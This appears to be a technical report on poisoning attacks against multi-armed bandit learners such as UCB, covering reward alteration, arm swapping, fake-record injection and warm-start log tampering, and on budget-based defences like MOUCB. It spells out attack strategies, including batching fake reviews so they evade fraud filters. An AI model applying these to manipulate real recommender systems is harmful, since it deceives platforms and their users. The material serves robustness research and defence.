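# Upper confidence bound algorithms that allow for the largest bias an attacker can add, and what that protection costs in regret

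## Bandit algorithms, UCB and how a small attack misleads it

A multi-armed bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. In each of T rounds, an algorithm called the learner picks one of K options and sees a random reward for that option only. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", so the options are called arms, and choosing an arm once is called a pull. Companies use bandit algorithms to recommend news articles, place advertisements and improve search results, and researchers have studied them for allocating medical treatments.

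UCB (upper confidence bound) is one of the best-known bandit algorithms. It is simple and loses very little reward when feedback is honest, but since 2018 a series of papers has shown that an attacker who alters a small amount of feedback can make it choose a bad arm for almost the whole run. One group of defences assumes a limit on the tampering, calculates the most it could have shifted each arm's average, and widens the confidence bounds to match. Liu and Lai proposed the central example, MOUCB (maximum offset upper confidence bound), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, along with an attack of their own. Wider bounds reduce reward even when nobody attacks, and the argument for accepting that loss depends on how plain UCB decides which arms to ignore.

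### UCB with honest feedback

Suppose a news site has two stories for the top of its front page, one about the harbour and one with a recipe. Each visitor is a round, showing a story is a pull, and the reward is the number of minutes the visitor spends reading. The harbour story averages 2.0 minutes and the recipe 1.5, but the site can only learn this by showing both.

The best arm is the one with the largest true mean reward, here the harbour story. The gap of another arm a, written Δ_a, is the best arm's mean minus the mean of arm a, so the recipe has a gap of 0.5 minutes. Regret is the expected reward the learner loses over T rounds by not always pulling the best arm. Each pull of arm a loses Δ_a on average, so regret is the sum over arms of Δ_a times the expected number of pulls of a.

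Individual visitors vary, so an average over a few can mislead. The usual assumption is that rewards are σ²-sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that large deviations from the mean are no more likely than under a bell curve with standard deviation σ. After N pulls of an arm without an attack, the probability that its observed average differs from its true mean by η or more is then at most 2·exp(−Nη²/2σ²). Any reward that always lies between 0 and 1 satisfies the assumption with σ = 1/2. In the attack papers, the learner generally knows σ, and the attacker usually does too.

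UCB pulls each arm once and from then on pulls the arm with the largest index. In the version that most of the attack literature uses, the index of arm a in round t is

μ̂_a + 3σ·√(log t / N_a)

where μ̂_a is the observed average reward of arm a, N_a is the number of times the learner has pulled it so far, and log is the natural logarithm. The square-root term is an allowance for uncertainty. It shrinks as the arm collects pulls, and it grows, very slowly, while the arm waits. An arm can earn its next pull by having a high average or by having a short record.

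With honest feedback, this rule almost stops pulling bad arms. Suppose that every arm's average lies within its allowance of the true mean, which is very likely. Then the best arm's index is at least its true mean, and a worse arm a has an index of at most its own true mean plus twice its allowance. The rule can therefore pull arm a only while twice that allowance is at least Δ_a, which is no longer the case once N_a exceeds 36σ²·log T/Δ_a². Each pull of arm a adds Δ_a to the regret, so the arm contributes at most about 36σ²·log T/Δ_a. The total regret grows only logarithmically with T. This is UCB's clean regret, meaning its regret when nobody attacks.

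The count is usually smaller, because the averages tend to sit near the true means and the site passes over the recipe once a single allowance has shrunk to the size of the gap. If σ = 0.5 minutes, then 3σ = 1.5, and setting 1.5·√(log t / N) equal to the gap of 0.5 gives N = 9·log t. Over a million visitors, log T is 13.8, so the site shows the recipe about 120 times and loses about 60 minutes of reading out of two million. Over a trillion visitors, the loss only doubles, to about 120 minutes.

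### One spoiled reward

An attacker can exploit the same arithmetic. UCB keeps regret low by giving almost no further pulls to an arm that looks bad, but it cannot tell whether the arm is bad or an attacker has made it look bad. If an attacker ruins the harbour story's record early, UCB will stop showing the story, and without readers it will get no honest feedback to correct the record.

Suppose the attacker wants the recipe on the front page and can alter the reading times that reach the learner. UCB begins by showing each story once. The harbour story's reader stays 2.0 minutes, but the attacker subtracts 6.1 and reports −4.1. This is the only number the attacker changes. With N = 1, the harbour story's index in round t is −4.1 + 1.5·√(log t). The recipe's index never falls much below its true mean of 1.5, so the harbour story can't overtake it until √(log t) reaches about 3.73, a little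 after round 1.1 million. If the run ends at a million visitors, UCB shows the harbour story exactly once. The site loses half a minute on every later visit, about 500,000 minutes in all, compared with 60 without the attack.

Without further interference, the algorithm would eventually pull the arm again. If the arm has N pulls and its average is D below the leader's, its allowance closes the gap only when 3σ·√(log t / N) = D, in round t = exp(N·D²/9σ²). The wait grows exponentially with both N and D². Chance seldom produces a gap of several σ over more than a few pulls, so arms recover quickly without an attack, but an attacker can choose D and so make the wait much longer.

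A site that checked its data would throw out a reading time of −4.1 minutes, so suppose the attacker must report plausible values, the lowest of which is zero. One spoiled reading is then not enough, because an average of 0 plus an allowance of 1.5·√(log t) soon exceeds 1.5. UCB shows the harbour story again, and the attacker reports zero again each time. With every reading at zero, the story's index exceeds the recipe's only while 1.5·√(log t / N) is above 1.5, which means while N is below log t. By the millionth visitor, UCB has shown the harbour story about 14 times and the attacker has removed about 28 minutes of reported reading. That is more than the single change of 6.1 minutes, but still tiny compared with the half-million minutes the site loses.

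### Attacks that change the reward

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) presented the first attack of this kind that needs no knowledge of the arms' true means. The attacker sees which arm the learner pulled and the resulting reward, then decides how much to subtract before passing the reward to the learner. The paper defines the attack's cost as the sum of the absolute changes to the rewards. Such an attacker is plausible in a large recommendation system, where separate components choose the article, collect the clicks and update the policy, and someone may be able to alter the records as they pass between them. Jun and colleagues list several possible uses, including steering readers of one political camp toward articles that harden or convert their views, and preventing certain readers from ever seeing an important story.

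An attacker who knew the true means could subtract slightly more than an arm's advantage over the target each time the learner pulled that arm. The target would then be the best arm under the altered rewards, and UCB would settle on it as efficiently as it normally settles on the best arm. An attacker who didn't know the means could subtract a fixed amount, but this works only if the amount exceeds the largest advantage that any arm has over the target, and the attacker couldn't be sure that it did. Raising the target's own rewards is worse, because the attacker would have to do so every time the learner pulled the target. After a successful attack that is nearly every round, so the total change to the rewards would grow in proportion to T.

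Jun and colleagues have the attacker use the observed rewards to estimate how much to subtract. The attacker leaves the first K rounds alone. Then, each time UCB pulls a non-target arm, the attacker subtracts the smallest amount that brings the arm's observed average down to the target's average, minus twice a noise width β, minus a safety margin m. The noise width covers random variation in the target's observed average, so that a later run of low rewards from the target does not undo the attack. The safety margin limits how often UCB returns to the non-target arm, because UCB pulls it again only when its allowance exceeds m, which happens at most about 9σ²·log T/m² times. With m of the order of σ, both the number of non-target pulls and the total amount subtracted grow as log T, and UCB pulls the target in all the remaining rounds. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where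 β depends on the failure probability δ, and it covers any suboptimal target, including the worst arm. It assumes no limit on how much the attacker may subtract in one round.

The simulations support this. With two arms and ten million rounds, UCB pulled the worse arm 156 times without an attack and in all but 2 rounds under attack. Those two pulls of the better arm fit the attack's design, which leaves the reward from the first unchanged and corrupts the reward from the second. Most of the total change to the rewards came at the beginning of the run, and the total grew slowly after that.

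### Whether the attacker needs log T or less

Jun and colleagues also noticed that an attacker who knows T in advance can do better by choosing a margin of about σ·√(log T). This lowers each arm's rewards so far that UCB never pulls it again, and the total change to the rewards then grows only as √(log T). They left open whether an attacker could do as well without knowing T. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, showed that this is possible. The attacker sets the margin to 3σ·1.1ⁿ after an arm's n-th pull, so the margin grows by a constant factor with each pull. It overtakes √(log t) after a number of pulls of order log log T, which is small for any realistic run, and the total change stays at order √(log T) apart from log log factors. Zuo also proved that no attack on UCB can succeed with a smaller total change, up to those factors. A later version, Zuo (2024),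 *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, extended the study to Thompson sampling and ε-greedy, with matching lower bounds.

Rangi, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2021), in *Secure-UCB*, proved that when every reward stays between 0 and 1, before and after tampering, an attacker needs a total change of order log T to make UCB's regret proportional to T. An attack with a total change of order √(log T) should therefore fail in their setting. It can succeed in Zuo's because Zuo lets the attacker subtract any amount from a reward.

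Zuo's own cost estimate shows how much hangs on this. Suppose that UCB pulls a good arm c times over the run and that the attacker keeps it below the target. The arm's average has to fall by its advantage over the target, Δ, plus its allowance, and the attacker pays for that fall on each of the c pulls. The cost is therefore about

c·(Δ + 3σ·√(log T / c)) = c·Δ + 3σ·√(c·log T)

which increases with c. An attacker should see to it that the good arm gets as few pulls as possible. With unlimited changes c can be 1, and the cost is Δ + 3σ·√(log T). In the example of the two stories that is 0.5 + 5.6, the 6.1 minutes of the single spoiled reading.

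With bounded rewards c cannot stay that small. Rangi and colleagues proved that, after an initial period whose length depends on K, UCB has pulled every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t, even if an adversary chose all the rewards, as long as they lie between 0 and 1. Their version of UCB has the allowance √(8·log t / N), which exceeds 2.8 for any arm with fewer than log t pulls. No average can exceed 1, so an arm pulled many times has an index only slightly above 1, and a neglected arm has a higher index even if its average is 0. For two arms the initial period is about 13,000 rounds. Putting c = log T into the cost formula gives (Δ + 3σ)·log T, which is again 28 minutes in the example. The two results are consistent because they differ in how large a single change may be, and Rangi and colleagues explain the contrast with Zuo the same way.

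| Two-story example | Million visitors | Trillion visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Change needed, any value allowed | 6.1 minutes, 1 reading | 8.4 minutes, 1 reading |
| Change needed, no reading below zero | 28 minutes, 14 readings | 56 minutes, 28 readings |

For a system that records clicks or star ratings, log T is the relevant rate. This is slightly reassuring, because UCB keeps returning to rarely chosen arms, which gives it a minimal protection that does not appear in the unbounded analysis. Below the log T threshold, Rangi and colleagues guarantee only that regret grows more slowly than T. Their bound still allows it to grow as the square root of T or faster, far above UCB's regret without an attack. They also show that a total change of order log T is enough for a successful attack on any algorithm whose regret without an attack is of order log T.

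Zuo compared UCB with ε-greedy, which usually pulls the arm with the best average and occasionally pulls one at random. Against ε-greedy, the attacker must change rewards by a total of order log T, even when there is no limit on the size of each change. This is because the random pulls select the good arm about log T times however bad its record looks, and the attacker has to alter the reward each time. UCB has no random pulls, and Zuo concluded that it is perhaps the most easily exploited of the common algorithms.

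### Swapping the chosen arm

Liu and Lai's attacker can change which arm is pulled but cannot change the rewards. The learner chooses an arm, the attacker may replace it with another, and the learner receives a genuine reward from the substitute but credits it to the arm it chose. The attack is measured by the number of rounds in which the attacker makes a swap. This attacker is weaker than one who can write rewards, because the false feedback can never be worse than what some real arm produces.

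Such an attacker can do nothing useful with only two arms, so the example needs a third story, a horoscope that holds readers for 1.0 minute. The attacker still wants to promote the recipe, so each time UCB chooses the harbour story, the attacker shows the horoscope instead. The learner's average for the harbour story drifts toward 1.0, while the recipe's average stays near 1.5 because the attacker doesn't interfere when UCB chooses it. The recipe now appears better by half a minute, so by the calculation used earlier for the recipe, UCB chooses the harbour story only about 120 times in a million rounds.

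That assumes the attacker knows which arm is worst. Liu and Lai drop the assumption by having the attacker run a bandit algorithm in reverse. The attacker sees which arm really produced each reward, so it can average each arm's rewards correctly, while the learner cannot. When UCB picks a non-target arm, the attacker substitutes the arm with the smallest lower confidence bound, which is the attacker's average for that arm minus the noise width. An arm with a small lower bound either has a low average or has been pulled only a few times, so the attacker explores just enough to find the worst arm and then uses it nearly every time. Liu and Lai prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ and for T above a modest threshold, UCB pulls the target T − O(log T) times and the attacker makes O(log T) swaps. The leading factor in their bound grows with the noise and is inversely proportional to the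 square of the gap between the mean rewards of the target and the worst arm, so the bound is much larger when the target is barely better than the worst arm.

The experiment used ten arms with means from 0.1 to 1.0, and the attack targeted the second worst, with mean 0.2. Over ten million rounds, the attack made UCB pull that arm very often, and its cost grew logarithmically, as predicted.

The method fails if the target is the worst arm. Every reward the learner sees comes from a real arm, so the attacker can't keep any arm's average below the worst mean for long. By swapping away the other arms, the attacker can at most make them tie with the target, and UCB splits its pulls among tied arms. (The attack therefore needs at least three arms, because with two the only target that isn't the worst arm is the best one, and promoting that harms nobody.) To break the tie, the attacker must raise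 the target's average by substituting the best arm on some of the target's pulls. Those pulls number nearly T, so a few good rewards barely change the average. If the attacker wanted the horoscope to win and gave it 14 harbour-story readings over a million rounds, its average would rise by 0.000014 minutes.

Liu and Lai prove that no attack limited to O(log T) swaps can make UCB pull the worst arm in all but O(log T) rounds, even if the attacker knows every mean. They don't establish how far short the attack must fall, because they give the number of other pulls only as order T^α and specify only that α is at most 1. A separate calculation gives a more precise result for an attacker who knows the means. Swapping more of the target's pulls gives it a larger apparent lead, so UCB tries the other arms less often, but each of those trials also needs a swap. The best balance between the two takes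 about T^(2/3) swaps, up to logarithmic factors. For the horoscope, this is roughly 75,000 tampered rounds in a million, compared with about 120 for the recipe. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) finds the same growth for a target near the bottom of the reward range and an attacker who can only plant records in the data that a learner starts with. In both cases the attacker cannot make the other arms look clearly worse than the target, and has to make the target look better instead.

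### Fake records instead of altered ones

In most attacks up to 2024, the attacker could change the feedback in every round, often by any amount. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this overstates an attacker's power on real platforms in one respect and understates it in another. An attacker can't overwrite the ratings of thousands of genuine restaurant customers round after round, but can register fake accounts and review any restaurant, whether or not the system has just recommended it. The paper's attacker therefore leaves genuine feedback alone and adds invented pairs of arm and reward, with each reward in the valid range, which the learner treats as real.

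A fake low rating reduces both parts of an arm's index. It pulls down the average, and because the learner counts it as a pull, it also shrinks the allowance that would have led UCB to try the arm again. Zeng and colleagues prove a lemma about the exponential wait described earlier. Once an arm with N recorded pulls has an average below the target's by a margin of 3σ·d plus twice the noise width, where the attacker chooses d, UCB does not choose that arm again before round exp(N·d²), with probability at least 1 − δ. The attacker therefore waits until an arm has about log T/d² pulls, then adds enough minimum ratings to push its average below that threshold, and can leave the arm alone for the rest of the run. The number of fake records grows as log T, the order that Rangi and colleagues found necessary for altered rewards within a bounded range. A variant adds the fake records in small batches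 with pauses between them, to avoid a burst of bad reviews that a fraud filter would catch, and has a bound of the same order.

Zeng and colleagues tried both versions on ten films from MovieLens, a public set of film ratings. They reduced the ratings to like or dislike and made the least popular film the target. Across a million records, UCB chose that film 99.68 per cent of the time. The attack depended on timing. When the same number of fake ratings per film was injected at random moments, UCB chose the target 0.02 per cent of the time.

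The main theorem does not cover the experiment. It requires the lowest permitted rating to be below the target's mean by more than three times the noise width after a single pull. With the experiment's settings, that gap would have to exceed 5, which is impossible when ratings run from 0 to 1. Zeng and colleagues also give a weaker condition that has to hold only at the moment of injection, when the target already has a long record and its noise width is small. For like-or-dislike feedback, the argument relies on this weaker condition. They also assume that the learner accepts every record without filtering or auditing, so the 99.68 per cent applies to undefended UCB.

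## Describing the attacker and choosing an attack budget

MOUCB and most related algorithms require the designer to set an attack budget, an upper limit on total tampering, before the first round. The designer has to describe the attacker before choosing this number, because the same number can allow very different amounts of harm. An attacker who can swap only 14 stories can do little harm to the front page, while one who can change 14 readings by any amount can ruin it by changing the first.

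### What the attacker can change

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) sorts the known attacks on bandits by whether they alter the reward that reaches the learner, the action the learner chose, or the context, which is information about each visitor that some bandit algorithms use to choose an action. Fake records, described earlier, are another case.

The kind of attack a system faces depends on where an outsider can get in. Someone who can write to the click database can alter rewards, and someone who sits between the learner and the page server can change which story is shown. Someone with a few hundred fake accounts can only submit ratings.

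The kind of access also limits how much harm one act can do. Showing the horoscope in place of the harbour story lowers the expected reading time from 2.0 minutes to 1.0. No swap on this site can do more, because 1.0 minute is the difference between the best and worst true means, called the range of means and written R. Crediting the harbour story with a fake reading time of zero is twice as harmful, because zero is 2.0 minutes below the true mean. If the attacker can write any number, the size of a single change has no limit.

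### Counting rounds or adding up changes

Liu and Lai's budget A limits the number of swaps, while papers on altered rewards usually limit the total size of the changes, C. A count works as a budget only if something else limits the size of each change, as R does for swaps. A limit on the total size doesn't require a limit on each change, although some papers impose one. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026), for example, limits each change to 1 and the total over the whole run to C.

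A designer can convert a limit on the number of corrupted readings into a limit on total corruption, C, by multiplying it by the largest possible change to a reading. If 14 harbour readings can each be wrong by up to 2.0 minutes, C is 28 minutes. The reverse conversion works only if there is also a smallest possible change. Without one, an attacker could use the same 28 minutes to lower 28,000 readings by a thousandth of a minute each.

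*Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) shows how to convert a number of attacks into an attack budget for a learner that must also stay within limits on two resources. Each attack lowers the reported reward by 0.20 and raises the reported use of each resource by 0.10, for a total of 0.40. In a run of 20,000 rounds, 250 attacks use 100 units of the attack budget and 1,000 attacks use 400. At 400 units, the method that protected both rewards and resource reports had a relative regret of 1.33 per cent, against 2.01 per cent for the unprotected method. With no attacks, the two methods had identical results, which suggests that the protected method's attack budget was set to zero. If so, the experiment doesn't measure how much regret a budget set too high adds.

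The units matter especially for MOUCB, which widens its bounds by the harm that A swaps could do. Liu and Lai prove its guarantee only for swaps, so a designer who expects 14 fake zero readings can't enter A = 14 and rely on the theorem.

### Before or after the learner chooses

The remaining part of the description is timing. In the attack model, the learner chooses an arm, the attacker sees the choice and the reward, and only then does the attacker decide what to report. In the corruption model, the attacker fixes the false rewards for every arm first, and the learner chooses afterwards. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, define a separate total for each. Write X_k,t for the true reward of arm k in round t, X̃_k,t for the altered one and I_t for the arm that the learner pulls. The totals are

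C = Σ_t |X_{I_t},t − X̃_{I_t},t| in the attack model

C′ = Σ_t max_k |X_k,t − X̃_k,t| in the corruption model

C includes only changes to rewards that the learner received. C′ includes the largest change the attacker prepared in each round, even if the learner pulled a different arm.

Wang and colleagues explain the consequence with a simple attack that makes the best arm look worse than the second best. An attacker who sees the learner's choice uses budget only in rounds when the learner pulls the best arm. Those rounds become rare once the attack begins to work, so the total may grow only as log T. An attacker who must commit first doesn't know when the learner will pull the best arm, and so has to prepare a false reward for all T rounds. On the front page with no readings below zero, the attacker who waits changes about 14 harbour readings, by a total of 28 minutes. The attacker who commits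 first has to take at least half a minute off the harbour reading for each of a million visitors just to bring it level with the recipe. The total is more than 500,000 minutes, nearly all of it taken off readings the learner never sees.

The example assumes that the attacker can't predict the choice. But plain UCB doesn't choose randomly, and in the corruption model of Wang and colleagues the attacker sees all earlier choices and rewards. An attacker who also knows the algorithm could calculate UCB's next pull and prepare a false reward only when needed. Many defences designed for the corruption model therefore choose arms partly at random. Wang and colleagues note that this randomness no longer protects the algorithm when the attacker acts after the choice. MOUCB also chooses arms by a fixed rule, so its designer gains little by assuming that the attacker commits first.

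Papers use different names for these models, which can mislead. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret* uses "strong corruption" for what this report calls the attack model and "weak corruption" for the other, while Wang and colleagues refer to strong and medium adversaries. A designer comparing two regret bounds should check the order of events in each paper, because an attacker who acts after the learner chooses can do much more damage with the same budget.

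### What the budget guarantees

A budget is valid if the true total of tampering stays within it. MOUCB does not require the true total or a list of the rounds the attacker tampered with. For a given budget A, Liu and Lai's regret bound holds with high probability against every attack that totals less than A, whatever strategy the attacker follows and even if the attacker knows all the true means. According to *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026), which covers rewards that depend on measured features of each option, any known upper limit on C can also replace C in the algorithm's settings.

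If the true total exceeds the budget, the guarantee is lost all at once. Wang and colleagues describe their budget-based algorithm as either robust or not, because the regret bound holds up to the budget, and beyond it the attacker may be able to cause regret proportional to T. Exceeding the budget by one swap doesn't always ruin the run, since the attacker may waste effort and the algorithm may have some slack. But an attack that exceeds the budget can push the best arm's upper bound below its true mean, and the learner may then abandon that arm, as plain UCB does.

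The extra regret from too large a budget is more predictable. MOUCB sets its initial exploration and the width of its bounds from A rather than the actual tampering, so a large A adds regret even if nobody attacks. Liu and Lai's regret bound grows as log T or as A, whichever is larger. A budget of order log T therefore keeps plain UCB's growth rate, and above that the bound rises in proportion to A. They describe A as a setting that lets the user trade performance against robustness.

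A should reflect how many swaps the attacker can make, not just how many a successful attack on plain UCB takes. That attack took only about 120 swaps on the front page because UCB soon stopped choosing the harbour story. If a learner keeps choosing it, the same attacker has a reason to make a swap in nearly every round. Liu and Lai had to limit the attacker in their own test of MOUCB, which had ten arms and ten million rounds. Because they had set the limit themselves, at 2,000 swaps, they knew that A = 3,000 would cover it. MOUCB pulled the best arm almost as often as UCB does without an attack.

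### Finding a number

Research papers generally assume the attack budget. In one experiment in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026), the attacker has a budget of C = 200 over 10,000 rounds, can attack only five of the ten arms, and tries to replace an arm's expected reward with −4. If the true expected reward is near zero, each attack uses about 4 of the budget, so the attacker can make about 50 attacks. An operator who described an attacker this way would need evidence for each figure.

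An audit is one kind of evidence. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021), by Rangi and colleagues, studies learners that can verify the true reward in selected rounds. Checking every round would make tampering harmless, but they consider that unrealistic because verification is costly. They use the checks to protect the learner directly, but a site could also use them to estimate a budget. If it checks about 3T/A of its T records at random, or slightly fewer when A is very small, and finds none false, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than A of the T records are false.

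| Limit to establish, in a million records | Clean random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 false records | about 3,000 |
| 120 false records | about 25,000 |
| 14 false records | about 190,000 |

A few thousand checks can therefore support a budget of 1,000, but random checks of the whole log are poor at ruling out the small attacks that defeat plain UCB. Sampling each arm's records separately works better. In the swapping attack, almost every reading credited to the harbour story comes from the horoscope, so a dozen checks on that story would expose the attack. A dozen checks on the whole log would almost certainly miss it.

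An audit also covers only the past, while the budget has to hold until round T, and a new attacker may arrive after the audit. It therefore helps to estimate the attacker's resources as well. Zeng and colleagues, in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, cite research on Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in return for five-star reviews, sometimes adding a commission. If each fake review cost the attacker 20 dollars, and no plausible attacker would spend more than 20,000 dollars, the budget would be 1,000 records. This method doesn't work for an attacker with access to the database, who can alter the thousandth record as easily as the first.

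A measured fraud rate is a share of all records, so the budget it implies grows with the length of the run. If one record in a thousand is false, A is 1,000 for a million visitors and a million for a billion. Liu and Lai allow A to grow with T, but when A grows in proportion to T, so does their regret bound, and the average loss per visitor is not guaranteed to shrink however long the site runs. MOUCB therefore suits an attacker with limited resources much better than steady background fraud. No budget helps if the tampering is large enough, because no bandit algorithm can then resist it without an extra resource such as verified rewards, as Rangi and colleagues note.

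### A valid budget that was too large to use

The correct attack budget may make an algorithm useless, even when the designer knows the attacker exactly. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) met this problem in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* when setting up existing robust algorithms for comparison with their own method. Their method trains a neural network against simulated attackers to pick each action from the record of past choices and rewards. In the harshest tests, the attacker could alter the reward in 40 per cent of rounds.

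One competitor was CRLinUCB, which Ding and colleagues designed in 2022 for linear bandits, where an arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of its features. Its recommended budget is the share of poisoned rounds, times the limit on the size of a change, times the number of rounds. Sasnauskas and colleagues found that the algorithm performed badly with this setting, so they also tried that budget divided by the number of rounds and a third setting in between. The table gives the regret of each version and of LinUCB, which has no protection.

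| Algorithm and budget | Regret, no attack | Regret, attack designed for LinUCB |
|---|---|---|
| CRLinUCB, theoretical budget | 110.9 | 108.0 |
| CRLinUCB, intermediate budget | 34.1 | 53.3 |
| CRLinUCB, theoretical budget divided by number of rounds | 2.9 | 35.6 |
| LinUCB, no budget | 3.5 | 35.2 |

With the theoretical budget, regret was about the same with and without an attack, which suggests that the algorithm had hardly begun to favour good arms when the run ended. Dividing the budget by the number of rounds removed almost all of the regret that the larger budget had added, but it also removed the protection. The reduced budget covers only about one average round of tampering over the whole run, so the theorem no longer applies. Under attack, the algorithm did no better than LinUCB. Sasnauskas and colleagues say the reduced budget roughly matches the one Ding and colleagues used in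 their experiments.

The same problem arose with a robust form of Thompson sampling, an algorithm that picks each arm with the probability that it is the best. In runs of 500 rounds with five arms, the budget was about 120 when based on the known amount of tampering and 12.7 under the formula recommended for unknown tampering. With either budget, the robust form did worse than ordinary Thompson sampling. With a budget of 0.5, it did slightly better.

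The budget of 120 could not work because the possible bias was larger than any difference the learner was trying to detect. If the learner divides 500 rounds equally among five arms, each arm gets 100 pulls, and a total change of 120 concentrated on one arm could move its average by 1.2. The true means in this test all lay between 0 and 1. A designer can make the same comparison before launch by dividing the largest total change by the number of pulls expected for each arm. On the front page, 120 swaps among a third of a million showings could move a story's average by less than 0.0004 minutes, so a valid budget causes no difficulty there. If the possible bias is too large, lowering the budget until the results look good removes the guarantee and tunes the setting to the attacks that the designer happened to simulate.

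### Tampering with data logged before launch

Many systems load a log of past records so that the learner can skip some of its early exploration, which is called a warm start. The attacker in *Beyond Reward Suppression* can tamper only with this log, but sees its genuine records and knows the learner's algorithm and the length of the run. Every fake reward must lie within the valid range, and the size of the attack is the number of records added.

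Suppose the site's log contains one genuine reading for each of the harbour story and the recipe, and the attacker adds 16 harbour readings of zero. The harbour story's average falls to about 0.12 minutes. With 17 readings, its uncertainty allowance reaches only 1.35 by the millionth visitor, so its index stays below the recipe's 1.5 and UCB never shows it. Every reading after launch is genuine, so a budget that counted only tampering during the run would be zero, even though the attack succeeds completely.

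Promoting a very unpopular target again takes many false records, because genuine feedback dilutes the false praise. Zeng and colleagues tested their attack on film ratings, with a target that fewer than 2 per cent of raters had liked. UCB chose that film in every round after launch, in every repetition. For ten films and a million records, their approximate formula gives about 124,000 false records, two thirds of them favourable to the target. An operator who has seen only the 16-record attack would not allow for so many, but a service that imports its ratings from elsewhere may have no good reason to rule out an attack of that size.

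If the learner uses the log, the budget has to cover false records in the log as well as tampering during the run. The log is easier to audit because it is complete before launch, and a designer who doesn't trust it can discard it and let the learner explore from the beginning. Zeng and colleagues assume that the learner treats every logged record as genuine, and they leave open how well filtering, auditing or giving less weight to old data would work. They also assume that the genuine log is small. A larger one would make each average harder to move, but it would also shrink the uncertainty allowances that bring UCB back to an arm with a bad record, and they have not worked out which effect is stronger.

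## Bounding the bias an attacker can add to an arm's average

An attack budget limits tampering over the whole run, but UCB compares arms by their observed averages. A designer therefore has to convert the budget into a limit, called the offset, on how far the attacker could have moved each average. Random variation also moves the averages, but its effect shrinks at a different rate as an arm collects pulls, so the calculation treats the two effects separately.

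### Separating noise from tampering

Suppose the learner has pulled arm a N times, and the attacker can swap arms. Write r_s for the reward from the s-th of those pulls and J_s for the arm that really produced it, which is a itself unless the attacker made a swap. The error in the observed average is then

μ̂_a − μ_a = (1/N)·Σ (r_s − μ_{J_s}) + (1/N)·Σ (μ_{J_s} − μ_a)

The first sum is noise, the total difference between each reward and the mean of the arm that produced it. The second sum is bias. Only swapped pulls contribute to it, and each adds the difference between two true means.

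Suppose the harbour story has four readings of 2.3, 1.7, 1.4 and 2.2 minutes, and the third came from the horoscope. The swap added a bias of −0.25 minutes to the average, but noise of +0.15 minutes offset more than half of it, so the average is 1.9, close to the true mean of 2.0. The learner can't identify the false reading, so it can't calculate the bias or the noise, but it can bound the size of each.

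### The offset for swapped arms

At most A terms of the second sum differ from zero, and none can be larger than R, the range of means. After N pulls, the bias is therefore at most

(A/N)·R

in either direction. This is the offset that Liu and Lai build into MOUCB. On the front page R is 1.0 minute, so with a budget of 120 swaps the offset is 0.5 minutes after 240 pulls. That equals the harbour story's lead over the recipe, and an attacker who spent all 120 swaps on the harbour story could have erased the lead. After 1,000 pulls the offset is 0.12 minutes, and after 10,000 it is 0.012.

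The formula is exact for the harbour story, because the attacker can replace the best arm with the worst. It overestimates the possible bias for the recipe, which lies half a minute from either extreme, so its average can't move by more than half the offset. The learner doesn't know which arm is which, so it has to use the full figure. It also doesn't know where the attacker used the swaps, so it bases every arm's offset on the whole of A, although the attacker can use that budget only once. The learner doesn't know R either, so in every round after its initial exploration, MOUCB calculates an upper limit on R from the arms' current averages and pull counts.

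### The offset for altered rewards

When the attacker alters rewards instead of swapping arms, a true reward exists before the tampering. Wang and colleagues compare the average that the learner sees with the one it would have calculated from the true rewards. The two differ by the sum of the changes divided by N, so the bias is at most

C/N

and the range of means doesn't enter. If the attacker has 28 minutes to take off the harbour story, the offset is 2.0 minutes after 14 pulls, enough to bring the average to zero. It falls to 0.5 after 56 pulls and to 0.028 after 1,000. For rewards between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues use a total allowance of √(log(2KT/δ)/N) + C/N, in which the first term covers the noise and δ is the permitted probability of failure.

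If the budget instead counts A false records, each wrong by at most B, the offset is (A/N)·B. The same limit applies to fake records, as long as N includes them. In the earlier warm-start example, the attacker added 16 zeros to one genuine reading of 2.0 minutes. The formula gives a bias of (16/17)·2.0, or 1.88 minutes, which matches the drop in the average from 2.0 to 0.12.

### How MOUCB bounds the noise

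The noise width has to hold for every arm and every number of pulls at once, except with a small probability δ. Liu and Lai use

β(N) = √((2σ²K/N)·log(π²N²/(3δ)))

The K under the root is unusual, since the allowance in plain UCB's index does not depend on the number of arms. The K comes from the way the proof handles swapped rewards.

The learner's record for arm i may mix rewards from all K arms, which have different means. Liu and Lai sort these rewards into K groups by the arm j that produced them. All rewards in a group have the same mean, so by the bound from the beginning of the report, the average of n rewards from a group differs from that mean by η or more with probability at most 2·exp(−nη²/2σ²).

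There are K² pairs of recorded and real arms, and a group can have any size n. Liu and Lai allow each combination a failure probability of 6δ/(π²K²n²). The sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, so these probabilities add up to δ. Solving for η gives an error of at most

√((2σ²/n)·log(π²K²n²/(3δ)))

for the average of a group of size n. Multiplying by n gives the largest error in the group's total, which may be written f(n).

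The last step adds the K group totals. Because f is concave, meaning that it grows more and more slowly, the sum of the K values is largest when all the groups have the same size, N/K. The total error is then at most K·f(N/K), and dividing by N gives β(N). The K² inside the logarithm cancels, and a factor of K remains outside it. (Some groups may be empty, where the formula for f breaks down. The result still holds for N of at least 1 and δ up to 1/3, the range in Liu and Lai's regret theorem, because spreading the same rewards over more groups only raises the bound.)

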